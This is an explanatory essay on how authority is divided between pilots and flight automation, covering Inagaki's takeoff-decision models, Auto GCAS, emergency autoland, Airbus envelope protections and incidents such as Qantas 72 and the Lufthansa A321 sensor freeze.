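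*Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) tests the two kinds of message in an experiment where the human makes the decision. The "Go" or "Abort" message was more effective than the conventional "Engine failure" caution, but such advice has a weakness that the paper calls time-fragility. "Abort" may be correct when it appears and wrong a second later, after the aircraft has passed V1. The paper argues that this can affect people's trust in the automation and their self-confidence, and it proposes and tests a display that makes the time-fragility visible.

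In related experiments the same year, the three researchers compared better displays with a system that could shift authority between the person and the computer. Inagaki reports that improving the display alone did not make decisions as accurate as they could be when authority shifted.

This result matters because the mathematics leaves open whether a clear message could make machine authority unnecessary near V1. The experiments suggest that people do not use even a clear message well enough. But Inagaki's summary gives the direction of the difference, not its size. The result also comes from the researchers who developed the theory, so independent tests with airline crews would make it much more convincing.

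Other engineers have tried giving pilots more information during the take-off run. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Test of Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Indicates Successful Use in Research* (1994) describes a computer-generated display that helps pilots monitor the take-off and decide whether to abort it. Such a display could reveal a problem earlier and leave more time before V1, but it would not help much if an engine failed one second before V1.

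### What the result depends on

Inagaki's proof is a strong argument against any rule that gives the same party authority in every situation. To refute both full automation and permanent human authority, it only has to show that the pilot does better in one situation and the computer in another, which doesn't require precise numbers. But a designer choosing the speed at which a particular aircraft should shift authority does need precise numbers, and small changes in them can reverse which party should have authority.

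The result depends partly on how reliable the alert is. In the worked example nearer V1, 80% of alerts were real, and the computer had the lowest expected loss. If only 50% were real, the computer's expected loss would rise from 4 to 10, while the distrustful pilot's would fall to 4.25. With the other figures unchanged, the computer does best only if at least about three-quarters of alerts are real.

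A very reliable sensor would weaken the case for the pilot. In the low-speed example, far below V1, the computer would do better than either pilot if more than about 98% of alerts were real. With a perfect sensor, the computer would never stop needlessly, and the pilot's judgement could only add errors. The first result in this simplified version therefore holds only if the sensor gives enough false alerts for the pilot's judgement to help.

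The result depends just as much on the losses assigned to each outcome. If a needless stop nearer V1 counted as a loss of 30 instead of 20, the computer's expected loss would be 6 and the distrustful pilot's would be 5.5, so the pilot should keep authority. Accident records can help estimate how often a late stop leads to an overrun, but they can't determine how many needless stops would be as bad as one overrun, or how to weigh minor injuries against a small risk of many deaths. Someone has to make these value judgements before the aircraft flies, and the pilot can't reconsider them when the computer applies them.

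The advantage of being go-minded also depends on the penalty for each outcome. In the simplified version, an undecided pilot should continue only if pG is less than (1 − p)N + S. The penalty for a late stop rises as the aircraft approaches V1, which favours continuing. But if the penalty for continuing with a failed engine were 20 instead of 10 in the same example, an undecided pilot would do better to stop.

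During a take-off, neither stopping nor continuing is as safe a default as shutting down is for a reactor, so the designer cannot simply program the computer to default to either one.

The model also simplifies what the pilot knows. Inagaki lists reasons to reject a take-off other than an engine alert, including engine fires, burst tyres and bird strikes, and some of these have symptoms similar to those of an engine failure. A pilot may feel a vibration, hear a bang or see birds ahead, but a computer that relies on an engine sensor lacks this evidence. The evidence gives the pilot an advantage only if the pilot can interpret it in time, and similar symptoms may lead the pilot to the wrong conclusion.

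The most serious omission is the case of an aircraft that cannot fly. The rule to continue after V1 assumes that the aircraft can still climb. If the controls have jammed, overrunning the runway while slowing down may be much safer than trying to take off. In that case, a computer that forced the aircraft to continue would turn a survivable accident into a worse one. A designer could try to make the computer detect such failures, but it would need reliable information about far more than the engines.

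V1 may also be misleading. If the crew enters the wrong weight, the calculated V1 will be wrong, and a computer that relies on it will switch from stopping to continuing at the wrong moment. Runway condition matters too. *Using Vmcg-Limited V1, Controllability Issues on Contaminated Runways and in Crosswind* (Huijbrechts, Koolstra and Mulder, 2019) addresses aircraft control on a contaminated runway or in a crosswind when the minimum control speed on the ground (Vmcg) limits V1.

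Later researchers have used models that follow a situation as it develops. In *Markov Decision Process Framework for Flight Safety Assessment and Management*, Balachandran and Atkins describe a system that normally only monitors the flight but overrides the controls when the aircraft is at risk of going out of control. A Markov decision process represents a series of choices with uncertain outcomes, so it can compare intervening now with waiting for more evidence. The designer still has to estimate the probabilities and decide how heavily to penalize each outcome.

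### Automation in today's take-offs

No airliner in service is publicly known to decide automatically whether to stop or continue a take-off after an engine failure. Pilots still fly the take-off by hand, as Inagaki (2018) notes in *航空機の自動化の光と影*, an introduction to the benefits and problems of aircraft automation. Some uncrewed aircraft take off automatically, but they have no pilot on board for a computer to take control from.

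Automation already handles other parts of the emergency. The Boeing 777's engines are so powerful that losing one during the take-off run can turn the aircraft more strongly than a pilot can easily correct. Inagaki (2002) explains in *絶対安全への挑戦*, an article on intelligent safety technology, that when the difference in thrust between the engines exceeds about 10% of their rated thrust, a computer automatically moves the rudder to help keep the aircraft on the runway. The computer does this without the pilot's permission, but the pilot still decides whether to stop.

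Aircraft computers also influence the decision by withholding information. Inagaki gives the example of an engine fire during take-off. Even if the sensors detect the fire, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or until about 25 seconds after V1. The delay makes an alarm less likely to startle the pilot into stopping too late. The pilot keeps formal authority, but the designer has decided in advance that the pilot should not act on this information during that period.

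Pilots might object much more strongly to a computer that worked the throttles and brakes. In his chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua, Inagaki writes that no pilot would accept automation that rejected a take-off while the pilot was trying to continue, so the computer in his model never does this once it is too late to stop. The same objection seems to apply a second earlier, when there is still time for the computer to stop the aircraft. Inagaki's mathematics sometimes favours the computer in that phase, but his model does not include a possible struggle between pilot and computer over the controls.

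In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, Inagaki (2005) suggests that the operator could approve automatic life-saving actions in advance. The computer could then act in an emergency without a direct command and still, in a sense, have the operator's consent. This would work best for actions that the operator would almost certainly want, such as retracting the speed brakes in the Cali accident. The idea is less convincing for a take-off, because a pilot who agrees in advance to let the computer decide cannot know whether it will recognise the particular failure.

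In the same paper, Inagaki gives the ground collision avoidance system for combat aircraft as another example of situation-adaptive autonomy in aviation. Its decision is simpler than a take-off computer's would be, because there is little doubt that an aircraft about to hit the ground should pull up.

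## Automatic ground avoidance and emergency landing in aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force has used it in the F-16 since 2014 and later added it to the F-35. The need to pull up is seldom in doubt, but timing is difficult because the system must act early enough to save pilots without interfering when they fly low on purpose.

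### How the system works

Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe a cycle that the computer repeats throughout the flight. It finds the aircraft's position on a stored digital map, extracts a profile of the ground nearby and predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an escape began at that moment. While the path clears the ground, the computer does nothing. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, meaning the wings produce five times the lift needed for level flight. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

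The hard pull is what allows the computer to wait so long. Ignoring the time needed to roll, an aircraft pulling out of a dive loses a height of roughly

v²(1 − cos γ) / [(n − 1)g]

where v is the speed, γ is the angle of the dive, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the strength of the pull as a multiple of g. From a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, a 5-g pull uses up about 140 metres and a 2-g pull about 550 metres. A system limited to the gentler pull would have to take over four times as high, where a fighter pilot may well be diving deliberately.

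On 5 May 2016 the system saved a foreign student pilot training in Arizona. He lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor, in another aircraft, called on him to recover. According to Shapiro's Air Force article *Point of Recovery*, the student had less than four seconds to live. The student later said that he woke up confused, saw the ground coming and pulled back on the stick. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the aircraft had begun to recover by itself before he pulled.

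This is soft protection because a conscious pilot can override the manoeuvre. The pilot can also switch the system off. But an override is of limited use if the system takes over by mistake close to the ground, because the pilot has almost no time to judge whether the takeover is a mistake.

### Why warnings were not enough

Engineers call flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground "controlled flight into terrain". It accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force figures quoted in Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*. A Defense Department analysis from 2005–06, summarised by Niedober and colleagues, found that the rate of these crashes had not changed even though numerous ground warning systems had been added.

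Fighter pilots who fly into the ground are often unconscious or have lost their sense of which way is up, and a warning cannot help them. A pilot who hears the warning may still misunderstand it or fly the wrong escape maneuver. Frequent false alarms also lead pilots to ignore real warnings.

In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel, pilot and physician, reviewed the crash data and added the flying hours that an earlier analysis had left out. According to Shapiro, Mapes concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because the pilot was incapacitated or reacted too slowly. In the terms used for reactor operators, the response time exceeded the available time. An earlier warning would not help an unconscious pilot, because the response time has no useful upper limit.

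In civil flying, information and warnings have done much more good. In testimony to a US Senate aviation subcommittee, Viola (2026) credits terrain and obstacle displays with cutting the rate of fatal terrain crashes in general aviation (mostly small private aircraft) by about 80%. These displays let a pilot who is awake and looking notice a mountain long before it becomes an emergency. However, Flying's *Don't Mute Aural TAWS Alerts, FAA Warns Pilots* reports that some pilots silence their terrain alerts as a nuisance, and that this has contributed to fatal accidents.

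### Three rules in order of priority

The designers of Auto GCAS worked to three ranked rules:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not impede. It must leave pilots free to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide by developers of similar software for civil aircraft, explains why the system's rules put preventing collisions last. Under the first rule, the system switches itself off if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, because its escape maneuver might fly the aircraft into the ground. Under the second, it waits if it can't establish that a collision is imminent.

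The second rule also protects lives indirectly, because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them. Suppose one version prevents 98% of ground collisions and pilots always leave it on. A more cautious version would prevent 99.9% if left on, but pilots find it so irritating that they switch it off for a tenth of their flying. If the risk were constant, the cautious version would prevent only about 90% of collisions. The real figure would probably be lower, since pilots would be most tempted to switch it off when flying low.

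This order leads to more missed activations. A pilot whose aircraft has a faulty sensor may lose the protection in cloud or at night, when it would be most useful. Reactor designers can tolerate many false trips to avoid missing a real emergency, but a false activation that causes a sudden 5-g climb in close formation could be fatal.

### The nuisance budget

To avoid nuisance activations, the engineers had to know how late pilots would act on their own. In 1997 flight tests run jointly with Sweden, pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the researchers spot recoveries that a pilot had begun earlier or later than intended.

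Pilots accepted an avoidance manoeuvre if it was timely and aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to turn. Niedober and colleagues report that "timely" could be approximated in all conditions as no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which an aggressive recovery would still miss the ground. Engineers call this interval the nuisance budget, and a takeover before it begins annoys the pilot.

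The time available for a recovery has to cover the computer's errors, because the terrain map, the measured position and the predicted pull-up are all slightly wrong. If the computer starts the recovery when it calculates that 1.5 seconds remain before it would be too late, and that estimate is one second too long, the aircraft still clears the ground with half a second to spare. If the errors could reach two seconds, the designers would have to choose between starting early enough to annoy pilots and sometimes hitting the ground. Accurate maps and navigation were therefore essential to the project. The first version, begun in 1984, relied on a radar altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below, and engineers added digital maps only in the early 1990s.

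Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. A fixed height is a poor measure because its value in time depends on how fast the aircraft is descending. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, show the effect in a civil standard for terrain warnings. In cruising flight, the standard requires a warning that leaves 200 feet of clearance after allowing three seconds for the pilot to react. Leaving out the pull-up itself, the margin in seconds is

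60 × 200 / (descent rate in feet per minute) + 3

A pilot descending at 4,000 feet per minute gets a warning 6 seconds before needing to act. At 250 feet per minute, the warning comes 51 seconds before, so early that pilots may learn to disregard it.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

By autumn 2010, Air Force researchers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If each recovery were an independent trial in typical conditions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560, at 95% confidence. The record is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works when the computer starts it, but weaker evidence about rare faults.

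Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force had counted four saves by mid-2016. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 figure of eleven pilots saved.

Counting a flight as a save requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. After the Arizona flight, the squadron studied the recording from the head-up display, which projects flight information in front of the pilot, and concluded that the student had been unconscious when the system engaged. He also regained consciousness and pulled up, so nobody can be certain that he would have died without the system, but it is very likely because so little time was left. The manufacturer has an interest in a high count, but the total is plausible. The Air Force had predicted from historical accident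 rates that the system would save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of the F-16.

The designers aimed to prevent 98% of the kinds of ground collision in the historical record. The FAA VAIL Project claims that no F-16 fitted with the system had flown into the ground in the eight years after installation, but it provides no accident records or comparison of flying hours to support this.

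Aircraft without Auto GCAS have continued to crash. A Japanese F-35A flew into the Pacific in April 2019, and Japan's defence ministry concluded that the pilot had probably become disoriented. Lockheed Martin planned to begin fielding Auto GCAS on the F-35 two months after the crash. The system can do little about an engine failure or damage that leaves the aircraft unable to climb. The U.S. Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version in 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

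### What pilots think of it

Since pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, its benefit depends on whether they trust it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with it. The pilots cared most that it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability and its escape maneuver, which resembled what they had been trained to do. They said that two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display, which come together as a takeover approaches, helped them anticipate it.

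Koltai, Ho and colleagues give more detail on the same group in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Pilots said the system never took over sooner than they would have acted themselves. Some had trusted it before flying with it because they respected the engineers. The pilots also described resistance elsewhere in the Air Force, where some people believed that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak" and that good pilots didn't need such help. Supporters therefore promoted the system as a way to improve combat ability as well as safety.

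Niedober and colleagues report that 65% of the pilots and 80% of 15 engineers chose level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale as the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with in this system. At that level, the computer acts first and reports afterwards. The pilots' acceptance is striking because their profession has long defended the pilot's final authority. It fits Inagaki and Sheridan's conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do. A system that intervenes only after any alert pilot would have pulled up rarely stops pilots from doing what they want.

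However, these pilots had taken part in the system's development, and programme staff helped recruit them, so they may have been more favourable than most. In a later field study, Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots in operational squadrons. In first-year results published in 2017, they also found that pilots generally accepted and trusted the system. This evidence is more useful because these pilots had to use the system in their daily flying.

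Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who expect it to save them will fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The two marks on the display could make this easier, since they show how much closer to the ground the aircraft can go. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

Neither interviews with 15 test pilots nor the count of saves can show whether that assumption holds. If some pilots took more risks because they had the system, some of its saves would be from dangers it helped create. A better test would compare how low and how steeply the same pilots flew before and after installation, much as researchers have done with the speeds and following distances of drivers in protected cars.

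### Two trials in small civil aircraft

Automatic ground avoidance could also benefit small private aircraft. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that it could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents in US general aviation, or about 110 deaths a year. NASA has developed a version for these aircraft, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored two evaluations that seem to contradict each other.

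LeClair and colleagues, of Blackbird Aerospace, flew NASA's software in an aircraft with a commercially available autopilot. They made 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours and reported few nuisance activations while cruising, at 500 feet and near airports. Hook and colleagues, of the University of Tulsa, ran the software on recorded flights by Cessna 172s, a common training aircraft, around Van Nuys, California. They classed at least one activation as unnecessary in 34% of the 8,241 flight segments.

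Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The recorded flights produced 6,757 activations in 3,377 hours, or about two an hour. At that rate, the Blackbird team would have had over 120 activations, too many to describe as few.

The kind of flying probably explains much of the difference. Most of the Tulsa activations happened near runways, often during touch-and-go practice, in which a student lands, takes off again immediately and repeats the circuit. A short campaign by test pilots would include much less of this. The software ignores the ground inside a rectangle around each known runway, and when the researchers removed these rectangles from one month of data, activations rose from 1,819 to 3,482. But an aircraft lining up to land may be low while still just outside the rectangle.

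Differences in method also affect how the two teams' results compare. Hook and colleagues had to reconstruct each flight from positions broadcast about once a second, estimating the bank angle and leaving out the wind. Position errors sometimes placed an aircraft beside the runway when it was actually on the runway, and a few recordings contained false drops in altitude. The team also judged some activations during practice emergency landings to be warranted, but did not separate them out in the overall figure. The Blackbird team had data from the aircraft's own sensors and could ask the pilot what an activation felt like. The two teams also used different versions of the software.

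The Tulsa study is the better guide to how often ordinary flying would trigger the system, even if its exact percentage is too high. The Blackbird flights are better evidence that the equipment can work in a real aircraft, but there were far too few of them to establish a low rate of nuisance activations. LeClair and colleagues propose a goal of no more than one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours of cruising over mountains. Even if they had recorded none in their 61.3 hours, the true rate could still have been about one in 20 hours. In fact, their test pilots called some activations nuisances, including some that met the existing standard for terrain warnings.

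In over 60,000 simulated emergencies, Hook and colleagues found that ground-avoidance software for small aircraft prevented 98.45% of collisions. Many of the failures occurred in steep mountains when the aircraft was flying close to its stalling speed, below which the wings no longer produce enough lift. Small aircraft climb poorly but turn tightly, so the software checks whether the aircraft could escape by climbing to the left, straight ahead or to the right. It waits until only one of these options would still work and then flies it, which gives the pilot as much time as possible.

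Civil autopilots usually pull less than 2 g, and private pilots have less training than fighter pilots. LeClair and colleagues therefore consider it acceptable to take over from an unaware, disoriented civil pilot with 4 to 10 seconds left. This margin is far larger than the F-16's 1.5 seconds, which makes nuisance activations harder to avoid.

The risk ratio is a proposed measure of whether an automatic ground avoidance system is safe enough. It is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. The numerator includes collisions the system was never meant to prevent, collisions it acts on but fails to prevent, and collisions it causes. Suppose that 100 aircraft would crash without the system. With it, 20 crash in ways outside its scope, 5 crash even though it activates to prevent the collision, and 1 crashes because of a false activation. The ratio is 26/100, or 0.26.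 Any ratio below 1 means that the system reduces the risk.

The ratio alone would allow a system to kill some people as long as it saved more. LeClair and colleagues therefore set a separate, stricter limit on false activations that create a risk of collision, of one per 10,000 flight hours near airports and one per 100,000 while cruising. They also require that the pilot be able to disconnect the system at once. In clear daylight a pilot can usually see that a takeover is mistaken, but in cloud the pilot has to check other instruments first, which makes a false activation more dangerous.

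### Emergency autoland

Auto GCAS returns control within seconds, but a pilot incapacitated by a stroke cannot take it. Emergency autoland instead takes over for the rest of the flight. The American avionics company Garmin makes the best-known version, which first received FAA certification in 2020. It selects an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, broadcasts its planned actions to air traffic controllers in a synthetic voice, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. LeClair and colleagues cite it as a precedent for ground avoidance, because regulators have already accepted automatic engagement where doing nothing would probably be fatal.

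A passenger can start the emergency landing system by pressing a button. The system can also start by itself if it infers that the pilot is incapacitated. It relies on signs of trouble, such as the aircraft straying outside its normal limits or losing cabin pressure, together with a lack of response from the pilot. A pilot who is well enough to fly can cancel the landing with the autopilot disconnect button. This resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless the person objects, except that the pilot can object at any time until the end of the flight.

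The system may be wrong to infer that a pilot is incapacitated, because a conscious pilot may have other reasons for not taking over. Garmin confirmed that the system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically, and its synthetic voice reported "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

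According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, neither pilot was incapacitated. Both had put on oxygen masks, and they deliberately left the system engaged because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was a danger, and they did not know what had caused the pressure loss. If that account is right, the computer wrongly classed the pilots as incapacitated, but they could still cancel the automatic landing and chose to let it continue because they considered it safer.

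## Airbus limits that the pilot cannot exceed

In the Colorado emergency, the pilots could have ended the automatic landing by pressing a button. The flight computers of an Airbus A320 also overrule pilots, but the pilots have no button for going past the computers' limits. The computers will not let the wings stall, however hard the pilot pulls the sidestick. Normally the pilot goes on flying and the computers only cap what a command can do, so this is hard protection against a wrong action rather than a takeover. But if the computers misread the situation, they can push the nose down while the pilot is pulling it up.

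### The flight envelope

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. One of its most important limits is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Increasing this angle adds lift until the airflow separates from the wing and the wing stalls. Another limit is on the load factor, the ratio of lift to the aircraft's weight, because too much lift can break the structure.

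Computers can enforce these boundaries in a fly-by-wire aircraft because the pilot's stick has no mechanical link to the elevators or ailerons. It sends electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces hydraulically. The A320 family, which includes the longer A321, has seven of these computers. In ordinary flight, pulling the stick back asks for a load factor, not for a particular elevator position, and the computers work out how to deliver it. The A320's main limits are:

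| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Angle of attack | A maximum that varies with the flap setting and the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) |
| Load factor | −1 g to 2.5 g with flaps and slats in, 0 to 2 g with them out |
| Bank | 67 degrees, returning to 33 if the pilot releases the stick |
| Pitch | 30 degrees nose up (less at low speed or with full flaps), 15 degrees nose down |
| Speed | About 350 knots or Mach 0.82, beyond which the computers raise the nose |

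The bank limit is close to the steepest bank at which an aircraft can hold its height without exceeding the load limit. A level turn at a bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ, which reaches 2.5 g at about 66 degrees.

The angle-of-attack limit works in two stages, which the German accident investigation bureau describes in BFU's *Interim Report* (2015) on a Lufthansa A321. When the angle passes a first threshold, AlphaProt, the stick begins to command an angle of attack instead of a load factor. If the pilot lets go, the computers aim for AlphaProt. Full back stick gives a higher angle, AlphaMax, and no more. If the response is even along the stick's travel, the angle demanded is

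AlphaProt + s × (AlphaMax − AlphaProt)

where s is the fraction of full back stick, from 0 to 1. Both thresholds fall as the Mach number rises.

### How the protections disappear

Airbus uses the term "control laws" for the rules that turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under normal law, the pilot has all the protections. Under alternate law, the A320 keeps the load limit but loses the fixed limits on bank and pitch. Instead of the angle-of-attack limit, it has a stall warning and a nose-down tendency that the pilot can overpower. Under direct law, the stick sets the position of the surfaces, with no protections.

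The computers drop to a lower law when they lose equipment or can no longer tell which sensors to trust. Three vanes on the fuselage measure the angle of attack, and each feeds its own air data unit. If one reading strays too far from the average of the three, the computers reject that unit. If they lose a second unit, they have nothing to check the last one against, so they give up the protection. (MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX function behind two fatal crashes, acted on a single vane.)

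Dropping a protection that depends on doubtful data is sensible, but it gives pilots more authority when their instruments may be wrong. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft went into alternate law. The pilot flying pulled the nose up and kept pulling, which normal law would have resisted. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people aboard.

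A protection can also fail without anyone noticing. In 2008 an A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, during a check of its low-speed behaviour. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the official report by the BEA, the French accident investigators, water had entered two of the three angle-of-attack sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier. The water froze at altitude and jammed the sensors. The crew later slowed down to see the protection engage, but it did not engage because the jammed sensors showed a safe angle. The aircraft stalled, and all seven people aboard died.

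### Limits that hold and limits that yield

Airbus argues for hard limits by considering what a frightened pilot has to do in an emergency. Suppose a crew in cloud suddenly hears a ground warning. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot has a few seconds to judge by feel how to pull hard enough to clear the terrain without stalling the wings. In an A320 under normal law, the pilot can pull fully back at once, and the computers hold the highest usable angle of attack. They also retract the speed brakes when the angle-of-attack protection engages, much as Inagaki suggested for the Boeing that crashed near Cali.

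A less dramatic incident also supports Airbus's limits. In July 2012 the crew of an Air France A321 approaching Paris did not notice that their speed was falling. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) records that the protection engaged and that the flight ended without injuries or damage. Without the protection, the crew might still have responded to a stall warning in time, but they had already missed the earlier signs.

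Boeing prefers soft protection, which a pilot can override with enough force. On the 777, the control wheel resists when the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, and the column takes more force to pull back as the aircraft nears a stall. This is closer to Billings's principle of human final authority, and it lets pilots respond to emergencies that designers did not plan for. For example, a pilot about to hit the ground may accept damage to the aircraft in order to climb fast enough.

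Boeing's supporters can point to a 747 that fell out of control near San Francisco in 1985. Inagaki uses the case to show how automation can hide a problem. An engine failed at 41,000 feet, and the autopilot kept countering the resulting yaw while the pilots watched their falling speed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet. The recovery loaded the aircraft to about 5 g, twice the A320's limit. The aircraft was damaged but landed safely.

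The aircraft might have recovered even with a 2.5-g limit. By the pull-out formula used for ground avoidance, an aircraft in a hypothetical 60-degree dive at 200 metres per second loses about 510 metres of height in a 5-g pull and about 1,360 in a 2.5-g pull. The difference is about 2,800 feet, and the captain had 9,500 feet left. An aircraft with hard limits on bank and speed might also never have entered such a dive. But the case shows that an airliner can survive loads well beyond its limit, so a hard limit rules out a harder pull that a pilot could, on rare occasions, need.

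### The Hudson River ditching

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an A320, hit a flock of geese after leaving New York and lost almost all thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, glided it onto the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. He had started the auxiliary power unit early, which helped keep the aircraft in normal law.

The protection worked from correct data. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the aircraft was slow enough in the last 150 feet to activate the protection. Below 100 feet the captain gradually pulled the stick back to flare (raise the nose to soften the touchdown), and in the last 50 feet he held it fully back.

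The nose rose less than he commanded. The NTSB's separate performance study, quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, traces this to a feature that damps phugoids, slow swings in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back. In the last seven seconds the pitch went from 9.5 degrees to 11 and back to 9.5, although the stick was fully back for the final two. The aircraft hit the water descending at 750 feet per minute, with roughly 4 degrees of angle of attack unused.

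FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* states that the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB was more cautious, finding that pilots would benefit from learning that the protection may weaken their stick inputs. It recommended adding this to Airbus training but did not call for a change to the control law.

That seems a fair response to one event, though a pilot on the forum asks why the damping should act so close to the surface, where a slow swing has no time to develop. The same protection let the captain pull the stick fully back without engine power and without any risk of stalling. A stall at that height could have been far worse than a hard touchdown. The designers limited the angle of attack correctly but had not designed the response for landing on water without engines.

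### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet towards Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' final report, explains how the flight control computers came to act on those values even though the other two units were working correctly.

The computers normally averaged the angles of attack from units 1 and 2. If either reading differed too much from the other two, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled almost every kind of error, but not repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because the computers could accept a new spike just as the 1.2 seconds ended. They then calculated a dangerously high angle of attack in an aircraft that was flying normally, and commanded the nose down.

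The captain immediately pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The nose reached 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before returning to its previous height. Anyone not strapped in was likely to hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again, less sharply, and the stick again had no effect for at least two seconds. The upsets injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, 12 of them seriously.

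The pilots could do little to prevent either upset. Stall and overspeed warnings, which cannot both be right, kept sounding while a stream of fault messages appeared. None of the messages indicated that the flight controls were about to act on false data. After the second upset, a message showed that the aircraft was in alternate law and had lost protections. The captain flew by hand to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed there.

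Airbus first gave crews a procedure for the fault and then redesigned the algorithm. According to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), incorrect data from any one air data unit should no longer affect the algorithm. The manufacturer of the air data unit also agreed to improve the unit's self-testing.

The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and it judged the flaw to be within the certification limits for a failure of that severity. Peer reviews, simulations and a safety assessment in the early 1990s had all missed it. A system can fail very rarely and still have a flaw that nobody knows about until a particular pattern of bad data triggers it.

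### The Lufthansa A321

On 5 November 2014 a Lufthansa A321 left Bilbao with 109 people aboard. During the climb, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees, a normal value at the time, while the third kept working. The BFU explains that as the aircraft kept climbing, its Mach number rose, which lowered the AlphaProt threshold until it was below the frozen reading.

The co-pilot saw something odd on the speed scale and reasonably disconnected the autopilot. With the autopilot on, the protection activates only when the angle of attack is one degree above AlphaProt, but disconnecting it removes that margin. AlphaProt was then 4.2 degrees and AlphaMax 5.8. The computers calculated that the angle of attack was 0.3 degrees above AlphaProt and lowered the nose.

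Because the sensors were stuck, lowering the nose could not correct their reading, so the computers kept lowering it. The descent reached 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the computers' voting rejected the third sensor, the only one reading correctly, because it disagreed with the other two. As with the worn breakers at Salem, a shared fault had undone the benefit of having several channels.

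To stop the nose dropping, the pilots had to demand at least the frozen 4.5 degrees. By the stick formula, this at first took (4.5 − 4.2)/(5.8 − 4.2), or about 19% of full back stick. As the aircraft sped up, both thresholds fell and the pilots needed more back stick. The commander took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet, after losing about 4,000 feet. He then had to hold roughly two-thirds back stick to stay level. If AlphaMax had fallen below 4.5 degrees, even full back stick would not have been enough. Airbus later warned airlines that this could happen.

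The crew found nothing in their handbook that fitted the situation, so they exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians. The technicians first suggested turning off air data unit 3, which was connected to the good sensor. That changed nothing, and the crew turned it back on. The technicians then worked out that sensors 1 and 2 had probably frozen, and suggested that turning off unit 2 might be enough. The crew did so about 54 minutes after levelling off. With unit 3 already rejected, the aircraft went into alternate law, the protection stopped, and the commander could let go of the stick. The aircraft landed safely in Munich.

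So the pilots could override the hard limit by cutting off the data it needed. In December 2014 Airbus made this an official procedure, telling crews to turn off two of the three units, and European regulators made it mandatory the next day. A later EASA directive, *AD 2015-0087* (2015), covered replacing angle-of-attack sensors. The procedure works as an override, but it is slower than pushing harder on a control column. It also requires the crew to recognise the fault first, and the pilots in this incident had nearly an hour and expert help.

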